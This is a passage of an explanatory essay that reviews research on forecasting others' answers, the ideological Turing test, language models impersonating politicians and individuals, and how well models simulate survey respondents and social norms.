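When the majority was right, people who knew the answer made better forecasts. When the majority was wrong, people who were also wrong made better forecasts, which is the opposite of the Philadelphia example. Half of these answers came from the trivia test, where most forecasts stayed near 50%, so the results for the capitals alone might be different. Averages can also hide large individual errors in both directions. Still, in both rows of the table, people in the majority made better forecasts, whether or not they were right.

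### Self-projection

Self-projection, or assuming that others think as you do, would produce this pattern. Psychologists call the result the false consensus effect. People who hold an opinion give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. If everyone projects, people in the majority will tend to predict others' answers well and people in the minority will tend to predict them badly, regardless of which group is right.

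The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that projecting can be rational, even though the name suggests a mistake. Suppose a woman has no idea whether people like a new soup and considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. She tries it and likes it. From this sample of one, Bayes' rule says she should expect two thirds of people to like it. Someone who starts with the same belief but dislikes the soup should expect one third. Their forecasts differ by 33 points, although both have reasoned correctly. The ideal voters in the Philadelphia example project in the same way, which is why the "yes" voters forecast 86% and the "no" voters 71%.

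Grüning and Krueger cite research from 1987 suggesting that people project too little and would forecast better if they relied more on their own answers. But the argument applies to people who know little else about the crowd. Once the woman has seen a poll of a thousand people, her own taste should hardly change her forecast. The physics teacher in the boiling water example also had better evidence than her own answer, since she could have remembered what her pupils usually get wrong.

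### Radas and Prelec's proof

Radas and Prelec extend the theory by proposing that, in a survey about a new product, the people who best predict others' answers are the people who understand the product.

Suppose 60% of people will say they would buy the product if it is good and 20% if it is bad, and everyone knows this. If the product is good, a respondent who can tell forecasts 60% and is right, even if she doesn't want one herself. If it is bad, she forecasts 20% and is right again. A respondent who can't tell, and thinks good and bad equally likely, forecasts 40% in both cases and is wrong. Respondents who can tell whether the product is good therefore always get a perfect prediction score, and the others never do.

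Radas and Prelec tested the method in three online experiments with new gadgets, such as a Bluetooth tracker. They recalculated the share of people who said they would buy each product, giving more weight to better forecasters. In the first experiment, with 166 people, they compared the result with how many people in another group entered a lottery that committed the winner to buying the product. The average error fell from 12 points to about 11, but the drop was not statistically significant.

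In the other two experiments, with 200 and 500 people, participants could buy the products. Between 22% and 60% said they would buy a given product, but only 1% to 11% did. Giving more weight to the better forecasters significantly reduced the average error, from 37 points to between 27 and 29, depending on the statistical method.

Self-projection could explain much of that improvement. When most people don't want a product and everyone assumes others share their preference, those who say no will forecast best, whether or not they understand the product. Giving them more weight lowers the estimate, and real sales were so low that almost any lower estimate would have been more accurate.

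Some results from the first experiment support this explanation. For a device that makes holographic images, 29% said they would pay $9. The correction lowered this figure to 10% or less, close to the 11% of the comparison group who entered the lottery. For a smart light bulb, 81% said they would pay $10, and the correction raised this figure to 86% or 87%, although only 62% entered. Both corrections moved the figure further towards the majority's answer, but only the first brought it closer to the share who entered the lottery. Not every product fits this pattern, and Radas and Prelec acknowledge that they did not directly check whether the people they identified as credible understood the products better.

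### When the forecaster has read the polls

The proof assumes that the answer distribution depends on the product's quality and that respondents can work out the distribution only by knowing that quality. It also assumes that everyone knows how people would respond to a good product and to a bad one, so all respondents understand the people equally well and differ only in their understanding of the subject. The physics teacher breaks this assumption because she knows the subject but misjudges the people. The clerk who read off last year's poll breaks the assumption that nobody can learn the distribution without knowing the subject.

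Suppose a man wrongly believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania but has read that 67% of people say so. He forecasts 67% and gets a perfect score. A woman who knows the capital is Harrisburg forecasts 71% and does slightly worse. Radas and Prelec's method would count the man among the most credible respondents.

An ideal reasoner who knew that 67% of people said yes, and that 95% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, would conclude that it isn't. Someone who remembers only how people voted can go on believing that it is, because he doesn't know how they would have voted if the facts had been different. Asking him for that second figure, which no poll reports, might therefore reveal his mistake.

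A language model could easily be in the same position, since its training text may include polls, quiz results and lists of common misconceptions. The Philadelphia question is a well-known example, so a model may have read both the correct answer and how people divide over it. A good forecast from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it knows the answer, and an evaluator could test that better by asking for the answer directly.

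The theory's other assumptions also fit language models poorly, at least when models predict one another. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes-or-no questions and had them predict what percentage of language models would say yes. The predictions closely tracked how the models voted, but the models' confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. The surprisingly popular rule did not reliably improve accuracy. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. That is a very small set, but Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* found a similar though much smaller failure on 871 code-review items, where the rule was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote of four models.

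Researchers disagree about why the surprisingly popular rule fails. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues think that models trained on similar text make the same mistakes, which leaves no informed minority for the rule to find. The models' choices were correlated even when the researchers showed them a string of random characters and made them pick A, B, C or D. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that models are usually accurate enough for the majority to be right, so there is little bias to correct. They prove that, under their assumptions, the correct answer's average advantage is at least as large with majority vote as with the surprisingly popular rule. However, they calculated the forecasts each model should make from how often the models' answers coincide, rather than asking the models for forecasts.

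The two explanations could be true of different questions, because the rule applies only when the majority is wrong and a minority knows better. Where models mostly agree, each could predict the others' answers by assuming they will match its own. This self-projection would give accurate forecasts whether the shared answer was right or wrong.

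## Does passing as an opponent show that one understands the opponent?

In the ideological Turing test, a person has to pass as an adherent of an opposing view. Self-projection does not help, because a person who assumes that his opponents think as he does will give his own reasons instead of theirs, and they will notice. Passing requires presenting the opponents' reasons, which forecasting a poll does not, so it might be better evidence that someone understands why people disagree.

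### Caplan's challenge and Hannon's account of it

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in a blog post for Econlib (2011). Another economist, Paul Krugman, had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. To test this claim, Caplan, a libertarian, would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the fake. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Readers who guessed at random would pick out the fake one time in six, and Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more readers than Krugman would.

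The name refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing introduced it with a game in which a man pretends to be a woman (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, *Who are you?*, 2026), so asking a judge to tell a real member of a group from a pretender is close to the original idea.

Caplan called the ability to pass such tests "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". He also argued that if people can explain a position correctly and still reject it, the position is less likely to be right. This argument works only if passing requires understanding. Someone who has memorized the arguments for a position without seeing their force could recite them perfectly and still reject the position, and that rejection would be no evidence against it.

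Early attempts were informal. One libertarian blogger wrote liberal arguments for his readers and described their reactions in *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011). More readers thought he had failed than thought he had succeeded. He pointed out that they knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard, so they may have found fault with arguments they would have accepted from a liberal.

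The philosopher Michael Hannon made the test part of a theory of understanding. In *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy* (2020), he argues that political discussion can be worthwhile even when it brings nobody closer to the truth, because it can help people understand one another. For Hannon, empathetic understanding means grasping what someone does from that person's own point of view. To understand why a man named Harris voted for Donald Trump, we have to identify what Harris found desirable about his goal and see how it could look good to him. We can do this and still think he voted for the wrong candidate.

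People can easily believe they have understood Harris when they haven't, and Hannon recommends Caplan's test as a rough check. A Democrat who explains that Republicans voted for Trump "because they are stupid" would fail. Hannon admits the test is imperfect, and his version is looser than Caplan's because the candidate may write an essay instead of answering questions, and the judge may be neutral instead of an adherent. But a neutral judge can only compare the essay with their own idea of what Trump voters believe, which may be the same caricature the candidate started from.

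Judges also cannot see the empathetic understanding that Hannon wants to measure, because it happens in the imitator's mind and they see only a text. One writer might produce that text by imagining Harris's situation and working out what would matter to him, and another by remembering what Trump voters say on television.

### A hundred words as a member of the other party

Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols ran the test on American partisans and reported the results in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History. In 2019 they asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words starting with either "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". They assigned the openings at random, so about half of the writers had to pretend to belong to the other party. Anyone who convinced most readers would get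 a bonus. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and earned up to $4 for telling the real statements from the fake ones.

Over almost 12,000 judgements, the readers did no better than chance. They also found the fake Republicans just as Republican as the real ones. Committed partisans were as good at pretending as moderates, and having friends or family in the other party made little or no difference. On average, the writers correctly predicted what share of readers would believe them, but those who expected to fool more readers were no more likely to do so.

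In this experiment, neither Republicans nor Democrats were better at spotting fake members of their own party than fake members of the other. One of Caplan's readers had predicted otherwise in 2011, expecting a liberal posing as a conservative to fool other liberals much more easily than conservatives. The result is a problem for the test, which relies on adherents to recognize their own side. If they can't, a pass shows only that a statement looks like a typical real one to people who are bad at telling real statements from fake ones.

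The real and fake statements did differ. Some statistical methods did no better than the readers, but one classified about 70% of the statements correctly from their wording, and a later version using the language model BERT did better. It's unclear whether these methods detected mistakes about the other party or just signs of insincerity. A reader who tried the task online said he recognized one real statement because it rambled and included a very specific local anecdote. A Democrat who understands Republicans well might still have no such anecdote.

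Mike Yeomans reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The straw man effect* (2022). He asked supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the American health care law of 2010, to describe the most common arguments on both sides, and offered rewards for doing it well. He used language-processing software to compare the imitations with genuine arguments. Partisans could imitate their opponents only to a limited extent, and their imitations were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments. People who knew more about politics described their own side better, but not the other side.

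Mastroianni and his co-authors suggest that the difference may be due to the topic, or to their asking for a whole statement rather than a list of arguments. But the two studies' findings are more alike than their conclusions. In both, partisans had trouble telling imitations from genuine arguments, and software found differences between them. Mastroianni and his co-authors count the readers' failure as a pass for the writers, while Yeomans treats the differences the software found as evidence that the writers misrepresented their opponents.

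### Arguments that opponents agree with

For *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people in the UK, 100 from each side of the debates over veganism, Brexit and Covid-19 vaccines. Each person gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that an opponent might offer. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with these reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. They were not asked to identify imitations. An imitation passed if someone who really held the position rated it at least as highly as the average rating of genuine arguments for that position, rounded to the nearest whole number.

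| Writers | Position they imitated | Rating of genuine arguments | Rating of imitations | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| Non-vegans | For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Leave voters | Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |
| Remain voters | For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
| Supporters of vaccines | Against vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| Opponents of vaccines | For vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |

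The imitations came close to the genuine arguments in every case. The gap was widest for vaccines, where 54% passed. The pass mark was near the average for genuine arguments, so many of those must also fall below it, and the 46% that failed did not necessarily misrepresent anyone.

The result depends heavily on the threshold for passing. Non-vegans gave genuine arguments against veganism an average of 4.49, which rounds down to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan could therefore pass as a non-vegan by writing something that non-vegans felt neutral about. When Brand and colleagues required the rater to agree or strongly agree, the vegans' pass rate dropped to 32%, while the non-vegans' stayed at 71%. The researchers attributed this to the raters, since vegans agreed with almost any argument for veganism and non-vegans were lukewarm about arguments on both sides.

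Agreeing with an argument is also different from recognizing it as one's own. Non-vegans rated the genuine arguments for veganism 4.55 on average, slightly higher than the arguments for their own position. By this measure, a vegan who ignored the instructions and argued for veganism would have done about as well at passing for a non-vegan.

Before anyone rated the arguments, the researchers put them into the first person and removed insults so that raters couldn't tell which side the writer was on. One participant had written that people who refuse vaccines are idiots who think they will become magnetic. The raters saw a version in which the speaker thought he would become magnetic. The editing was necessary for a blind test, but it also removed the kind of contempt that makes Hannon's imaginary Democrat fail.

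Brand and colleagues found that people who passed had milder views of their opponents. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed under the stricter criterion denied that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed, but under the criterion based on the average, the figures were 58% and 56%. Non-vegans passed the stricter test more than twice as often as vegans, so much of the 26-point difference may reflect what the two groups think of each other rather than skill at imitation.

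Any link could run in either direction. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) assigned 203 people to argue for their own side or the opposite side of a divisive issue, either in writing or in a debate. Arguing for the opposite side reduced hostility towards people who held that view. The effect of writing was large at first but faded by the follow-up about two weeks later, while the effect of debating lasted. So making the other side's case can itself reduce people's hostility towards opponents, and may do so even when they make it badly.

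In the British study, people who read more about a topic or discussed it more with people who disagreed were no more likely to pass. Among vegans and non-vegans, both habits went with a lower pass rate under the stricter criterion. If passing depended on a deep understanding of opponents, people with more of this experience should have passed more often. The participants estimated these habits themselves, perhaps inaccurately. The task may also have been too easy for experience to help. Most adults in Britain have heard three reasons for leaving the European Union, and Brand and colleagues say that their test rewards familiarity with the reasons a group most commonly gives. They deliberately did not ask for good or coherent reasons.

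### Would questions expose an impostor?

One reader of the American study objected that it wasn't really a Turing test. Anyone can type "I am a Republican", he wrote, and writing a paragraph isn't very different. He thought judges should be able to ask why the writer believes something and what they make of evidence against it. Caplan's original proposal allowed an hour of such questioning. A person who has learned a list of arguments may have nothing to say when someone challenges one of them.

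Mastroianni and colleagues accept that questioning might expose more fakes, but they suspect that judges wouldn't know what to ask and that honest people would look suspicious too. An experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues gives this some support. Ten groups of three students who knew one another well played their Personal Imitation Game. In each round, one student, the questioner, chatted by text with the other two for up to ten minutes. One of those two behaved naturally, and the other impersonated that person. The questioner identified the real person in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%, which is too close to half to rule out guessing.

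The rules of that game kept the conversation on a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and disqualified anyone who tried to get around this with unrelated personal questions. The students therefore could not ask about the things an impostor was least likely to know. The result suggests that conversation alone is a weak safeguard, but it does not show how well a determined questioner would do.

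The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, of Cardiff University, have studied imitation games in which the questioner knows the subject. A member of a group questions two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to. The best-known pretender is Collins himself, who had spent more than thirty years observing and interviewing physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes. In a test reported in 2006, Collins and a physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven of the researchers could not decide which set came from the physicist, and the other two chose Collins.

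He had acquired what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a specialism without the ability to do its work. They argue that this is a real form of understanding, because someone who has it can follow a technical dispute, make sensible judgements about it and answer questions as a practitioner would. Their other examples include colour-blind people, who are good at passing as people with normal colour vision because they have heard others talk about colour all their lives. People with normal colour vision are worse at passing as colour-blind, because they have rarely heard much about what it is like.

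Collins had only nine judges, and they could not ask him follow-up questions. But they knew the field well enough to notice a mistake, and an answer about a gravitational-wave detector can be factually wrong. His success is therefore decent evidence that he understood the subject, at least as far as he could explain it in words. Someone who gives three popular reasons for being vegan has shown much less, because those reasons count as correct as long as vegans accept them.

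If long exposure to opponents teaches people to pass as them, we would also expect minorities to do better, since vegans spend more time among non-vegans than non-vegans spend among vegans. Brand and colleagues looked for this advantage and found none for vegans or for opponents of vaccines. Again, giving three familiar reasons may be too small a test to show the effects of long exposure.

Like Collins, language models have taken in a great deal of what physicists write without ever having built a detector. If he and Evans are right, lack of practice alone is no reason to deny that a model understands a subject, although philosophers have other objections to imitation tests. However, Collins also had decades of conversation with people who could correct him, which a model gets only indirectly from text.

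### Does Claude pass?

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic, Claude's developer, says that Claude should be able to make the best case for most viewpoints and pass the ideological Turing test by describing each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support". The evaluation of political bias reported in the same document does not measure whether Claude passes this test.

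Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. Each pair approached one topic from opposite sides, for example by asking for an argument for the Republican approach to health care and then one for the Democratic approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

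The score depends on how well the two answers match, so a model could score well by writing two equally thorough essays that neither Republicans nor Democrats would accept. A model could also understand both parties and still score low because its training made it reluctant to argue for one of them. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85%. This shows that the models apply the grading instructions consistently, but not that a Republican would recognize the Republican case. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of political bias could give quite different results.

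### Models in front of human judges

Studies that do use human judges have mostly asked models to imitate particular people. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) took questions from thirty episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which politicians and other guests answer the audience. They had a model answer each question as the guest would, and a cross-section of 948 members of the British public rated the real and imitated answers. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*, the model was GPT-4 Turbo and worked from each guest's Wikipedia biography.

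People found the imitations more authentic than the real answers. The difference was 0.66 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect, when they saw one answer at a time, but only 0.22 when they saw the two side by side. They also thought the imitations were much more coherent and kept closer to the question. Steffen Herbold told 404 Media that the coherence comparison was a little unfair because the guests had been improvising on television.

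The judges had only a rough idea of what each guest might say. They rated a real answer 0.46 standard deviations less authentic when the researchers attributed it to a randomly chosen public figure than when it carried the right name. But they judged about half of the imitations to be different in content from what the guest had really said, and only about a third to be similar, and this similarity had almost no bearing on how authentic an imitation seemed to them.

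The model could therefore pass as a politician while giving an answer that the politician had not given. A high authenticity rating is poor evidence that the model got the politician's views right. The different answer doesn't prove that it got them wrong either, since the same person might answer differently on another day. When Herbold and colleagues looked separately at judges who were very familiar with a guest, the ratings followed much the same pattern, but there were too few of these judges for the study to detect even the difference between right and wrong names.

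As with the partisans' statements, the judges missed differences that software could find. The real guests said "I think" and similar phrases much more often, while the imitations repeated more words from the question. In a preliminary test, a classifier distinguished real answers from imitations 89% of the time.

Judges who know the person being imitated are harder to fool. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built five imitations of one volunteer from more than ten years of the volunteer's private messages. Some were language models retrained on the messages, some looked up relevant old messages before answering, and some did both. The volunteer and the imitations answered 60 questions, half small talk and half about personal opinions. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years and five strangers who had a basic profile of the volunteer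 then ranked the answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's.

The friends ranked the real answers first more often than those of any imitation. The strangers preferred an imitation that had looked up old messages but had not learned the volunteer's style, a kind that the friends ranked among the worst. An answer that seems plausible for someone with a given age, job and education can sound wrong to people who know the individual.

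Friends noticed both style and content. Retraining the model made its small talk more convincing, while looking up old messages helped more with questions about opinions. The study covered only one person and used a small model with about 7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how well the best current models could fool a friend.

Wellyanto and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to build a stronger imitation of their lead author. They gave it access to 434,085 archived messages, the results of a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty of his friends, who had known him for 2 to 13 years, then played the Personal Imitation Game without being told that one player was an AI. In 10 rounds, they chose between the AI and a friend pretending to be him, and picked the AI 7 times. In another 20, they chose between the AI and the author himself,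 and picked the author 13 times.

Neither result is clearly different from guessing. If friends could pick out the author 65% of the time, researchers would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This study's twenty judgements are compatible both with an AI that is as convincing as the author and with one that close friends usually catch. In the study of American partisans, thousands of judgements averaged close to 50%, which is good evidence that readers couldn't tell.

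The friends' comments are more informative. Several said the AI exaggerated the author's habits, using too many emojis and the same greeting three times. Earlier research found that simulated survey respondents similarly exaggerated the differences between political groups. One friend called the AI incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't argue back, as the author would have. Failing to argue back is stronger evidence of a gap in understanding than overusing emojis, although the researchers note that their instructions to stay on topic may have discouraged the AI from arguing.

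The ordinary Turing test is easier in this respect, since the judge has no particular person in mind and can use only a general idea of how people write. Wellyanto and colleagues summarize experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which judges talked to a person and a model at the same time. The judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it was told to adopt a persona.

### What the judge knows

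A perfect copy of a human would be chosen half the time in such a game. A model can reach 73% only if it matches the judges' expectations of a human better than real humans do. The same goes for the *Question Time* answers that seemed more authentic than the originals, and for the imitation that strangers preferred to the volunteer. In these cases the model was good at producing what the judges would find convincing, which shows knowledge of the judges more than of the person it was imitating.

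For a political view, the obvious remedy is to use judges who hold it, as Caplan proposed. These judges know their own reasons but may not know all the reasons others on their side have. A Republican who cares mainly about taxes could reject a sincere statement from one who cares mainly about abortion. The American study suggests that adherents can be poor judges of short statements, and the British one shows that they may endorse an argument that isn't specific to either side. An evaluator should therefore mix in statements by real adherents and check whether the judges can recognize them before treating an impostor's success as strong evidence of understanding.

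Failing is often easier to interpret than passing. If adherents reject a statement because it attributes motives to them that none of them has, the writer has misunderstood them, but if they reject it because it lacks anecdotes or sounds too polished, the writer may still have understood them. Judges can explain why they rejected a statement, as the lead author's friends did after the Personal Imitation Game, whereas a percentage of correct guesses doesn't separate the two kinds of failure.

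Anthropic's goal requires a model to state a political view as its adherents would, but none of these experiments asked adherents whether a model had done so. A model that passed such a test would have shown that it can identify the reasons adherents accept. It could have learned them from the many statements of those reasons in its training data, just as most British adults have learned the usual arguments about Brexit. Answering questions from an adherent who knows the view well would be a harder test, especially if the questions were about a proposal so new that nobody on that side had written about it.

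## How well do language models predict what people will answer?

Conversations with adherents are slow to run and hard to judge. Surveys are easier to use because thousands of people have already given answers that an evaluator can compare with a model's.

To simulate opinions, researchers usually give a model a profile of a person. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a benchmark released in July 2026, described each participant in an American survey by age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. One prompt asked the model which answer the person would choose, and another asked for the probability of each answer. The researchers compared the predictions with the person's real answer, and the combined predictions with the answers of the whole population. Details that should make no difference sometimes changed the predictions. Reversing the order of the options changed about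 10% of Claude's predictions for the American survey, while repeating an identical prompt changed only 1–3%.

The method became popular in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues published *Out of One, Many*. They had a language model answer political surveys as Americans with particular backgrounds, and the combined answers reproduced many patterns in the real surveys. They called this algorithmic fidelity. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) explains it as how well the relationships among ideas, attitudes and contexts in a model reflect those in human populations. For example, simulated gun owners should vote Republican about as often as real ones do, in addition to the overall shares of gun owners and Republican voters being right. Doudkin summarizes two warnings that soon followed. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that telling a model to answer as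 a member of a group moved its answers only weakly towards that group's opinions. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated members of a group differed from one another much less than real members do.

### Whole populations

The July 2026 benchmark covered 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about politics, religion and morals. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between each model's answer distribution and that of the survey respondents. A score of 0 is a perfect match.

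| Model | American survey, single answers | American survey, probabilities | World survey, single answers | World survey, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

Asking for probabilities brought every model's predictions closer to the real distribution of answers. If 60% of people with a certain profile would say yes, a model that always names the most likely answer predicts yes for all of them, while a model that gives probabilities can account for the other 40%. But smaller models often failed to follow the format. Llama 3.1 8B gave unusable output for 85% of the world survey's probability prompts, and Haiku for 40%.

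*When Synthetic Users Fail* describes the best results on the American survey as essentially the human distribution, which overstates the match. For a yes-or-no question that people split 70/30, the models' scores of 0.011 to 0.023 are comparable to missing that split by 10 to 17 percentage points.

SimBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, covers a wider range of behaviour. It combines 20 datasets in which people from more than 130 countries gave opinions, described themselves, chose between gambles, resolved moral dilemmas and answered factual questions. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100, where predicting an even split among the answers scores 0. Most models scored below 20.

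Models did best at predicting answers to ordinary opinion questions and worse at predicting choices, such as which gamble people take. Even the best models often did worse than a guess that answers are evenly split when predicting how people rate jokes, whether they believe conspiracy theories, and how they answer a questionnaire about manipulating others. Hu and colleagues suggest that training models to behave well makes it harder for them to simulate people with views or traits the training discourages.

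Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised SimBench scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as people became more divided, and the base models did better on the most divided questions. Some of their advantage may be luck, because a base model that spreads its probabilities evenly after learning nothing about a question will be nearly right whenever people are evenly divided.

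More knowledgeable models were generally better at predicting people's answers. Among eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but only at 0.48 with scores on advanced mathematics. We would expect this if predicting people's answers requires understanding people, but also if it mostly requires having read a lot about them.

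Matching the answers of a whole population shows that a model has good information about how opinion divides, but the model may still be unable to explain why people answer as they do. The clerk in the boiling water example had the same kind of information and could not have said why anyone answered yes.

### Everyday norms

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate various acts were in various places, such as laughing at a job interview. Each person rated 50 of the 555 combinations of act and place on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's predictions of the average ratings were closer to those averages than any participant's own ratings were. Among the models released later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat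 96%.

The comparison favours the models, because the participants gave their own ratings while the models tried to predict the average. A man who dislikes gum will give a low rating to chewing it on a date, even if he knows that most people don't mind. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that the comparison is still meaningful, since people who judge what is appropriate are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is. That is plausible, but researchers would have to ask people to predict the average too before they could tell whether models predict norms better than people do.

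Some of GPT-4.5's mistakes suggest a poor understanding of the situation. It predicted an average of 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4, perhaps because churchgoers read Bibles and hymn books. It predicted 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7.

A model can do well at predicting how people rate everyday behavior by knowing that people almost everywhere consider fighting at a job interview worse than laughing in a bar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* reports a harder test, predicting how societies differ. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 combinations of acts and situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average ratings. Their estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real averages did. For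 a typical combination, the correlation between estimated and real averages across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33, whereas perfect estimates would have reached about 0.90, given the sampling noise.

The models were better at predicting where people object to kissing and flirting than where they object to talking or reading a newspaper. The researchers suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, so models have more to learn from. None of the four models reproduced the real differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the researchers asked in Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the four gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States.

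### What changes people's answers

Understanding people includes knowing what would change their answers, which survey experiments test directly. Researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and then ask everyone the same question. The difference between the groups' answers is the effect of the message.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, which matched or exceeded the accuracy of human forecasters. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in the model's training data.

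Predicted effects can correlate highly with the real ones and still be the wrong size. If three messages change support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the published version of the study that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its forecasts with people's forecasts worked better than using either alone.

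GPT-4 could often predict which message would work better, but it had trouble predicting how effects would differ by traits such as gender and ethnicity. Someone who understood why people responded as they did should have been able to predict some of those differences. However, these differences are usually small and hard to measure, so even an excellent forecaster's predictions might have correlated weakly with the measured differences. GPT-4 also did poorly on field experiments, which test interventions in everyday life.

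*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested much newer models on economics. The models read plans that researchers had registered for their studies, then forecast the effects without searching the web. Vivalt used only results that became public after the period covered by each model's training data. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies, in this case mostly between people.) Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082.

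Most real effects were small, so a forecaster could do fairly well by always predicting no effect. That strategy had a mean squared error of 0.040, compared with 0.035 for using the average of other papers and 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also exaggerated effects much less than GPT-4 did, although the studies were of a different kind. When GPT-6 Astra's forecasts rose by 1 unit, the real effects rose by 0.86 on average. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

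These forecasts are better evidence of understanding than matching a poll's results, because they concern what happens when conditions change. They are weaker evidence that a model knows why people respond as they do. A model could learn from thousands of earlier studies that reminders usually have small effects and cash payments larger ones, without knowing why reminders change behavior. An experienced economist might sometimes forecast in the same way. Bickley warns that a system can predict how people respond without understanding them.

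### Individual people

Models are much worse at predicting individuals' answers. On the American survey in the July 2026 benchmark, the best model only matched a table of each demographic group's usual answers. On the world survey, the same kind of table predicted 38.8% of answers correctly, while the four language models predicted between 17% and 28%.

The table had an advantage because the researchers built it from tens of thousands of other people's answers to the same questions, while the models received only a profile. The percentages also make the models look further off than they were, because many of the questions used a 10-point scale, on which a prediction of 7 counts as wrong if the person said 8. The gap narrows when near misses get credit. The best model was off by 1.83 points on average and the table by 1.74, so the models did no better than a table that ignores what the questions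 mean.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, studied why models fail to predict individuals' answers. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 answer as 100 participants in the World Values Survey, and the models did only slightly better than chance. One participant, a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education, had agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. A model playing him strongly disagreed, saying he valued education equally for both.

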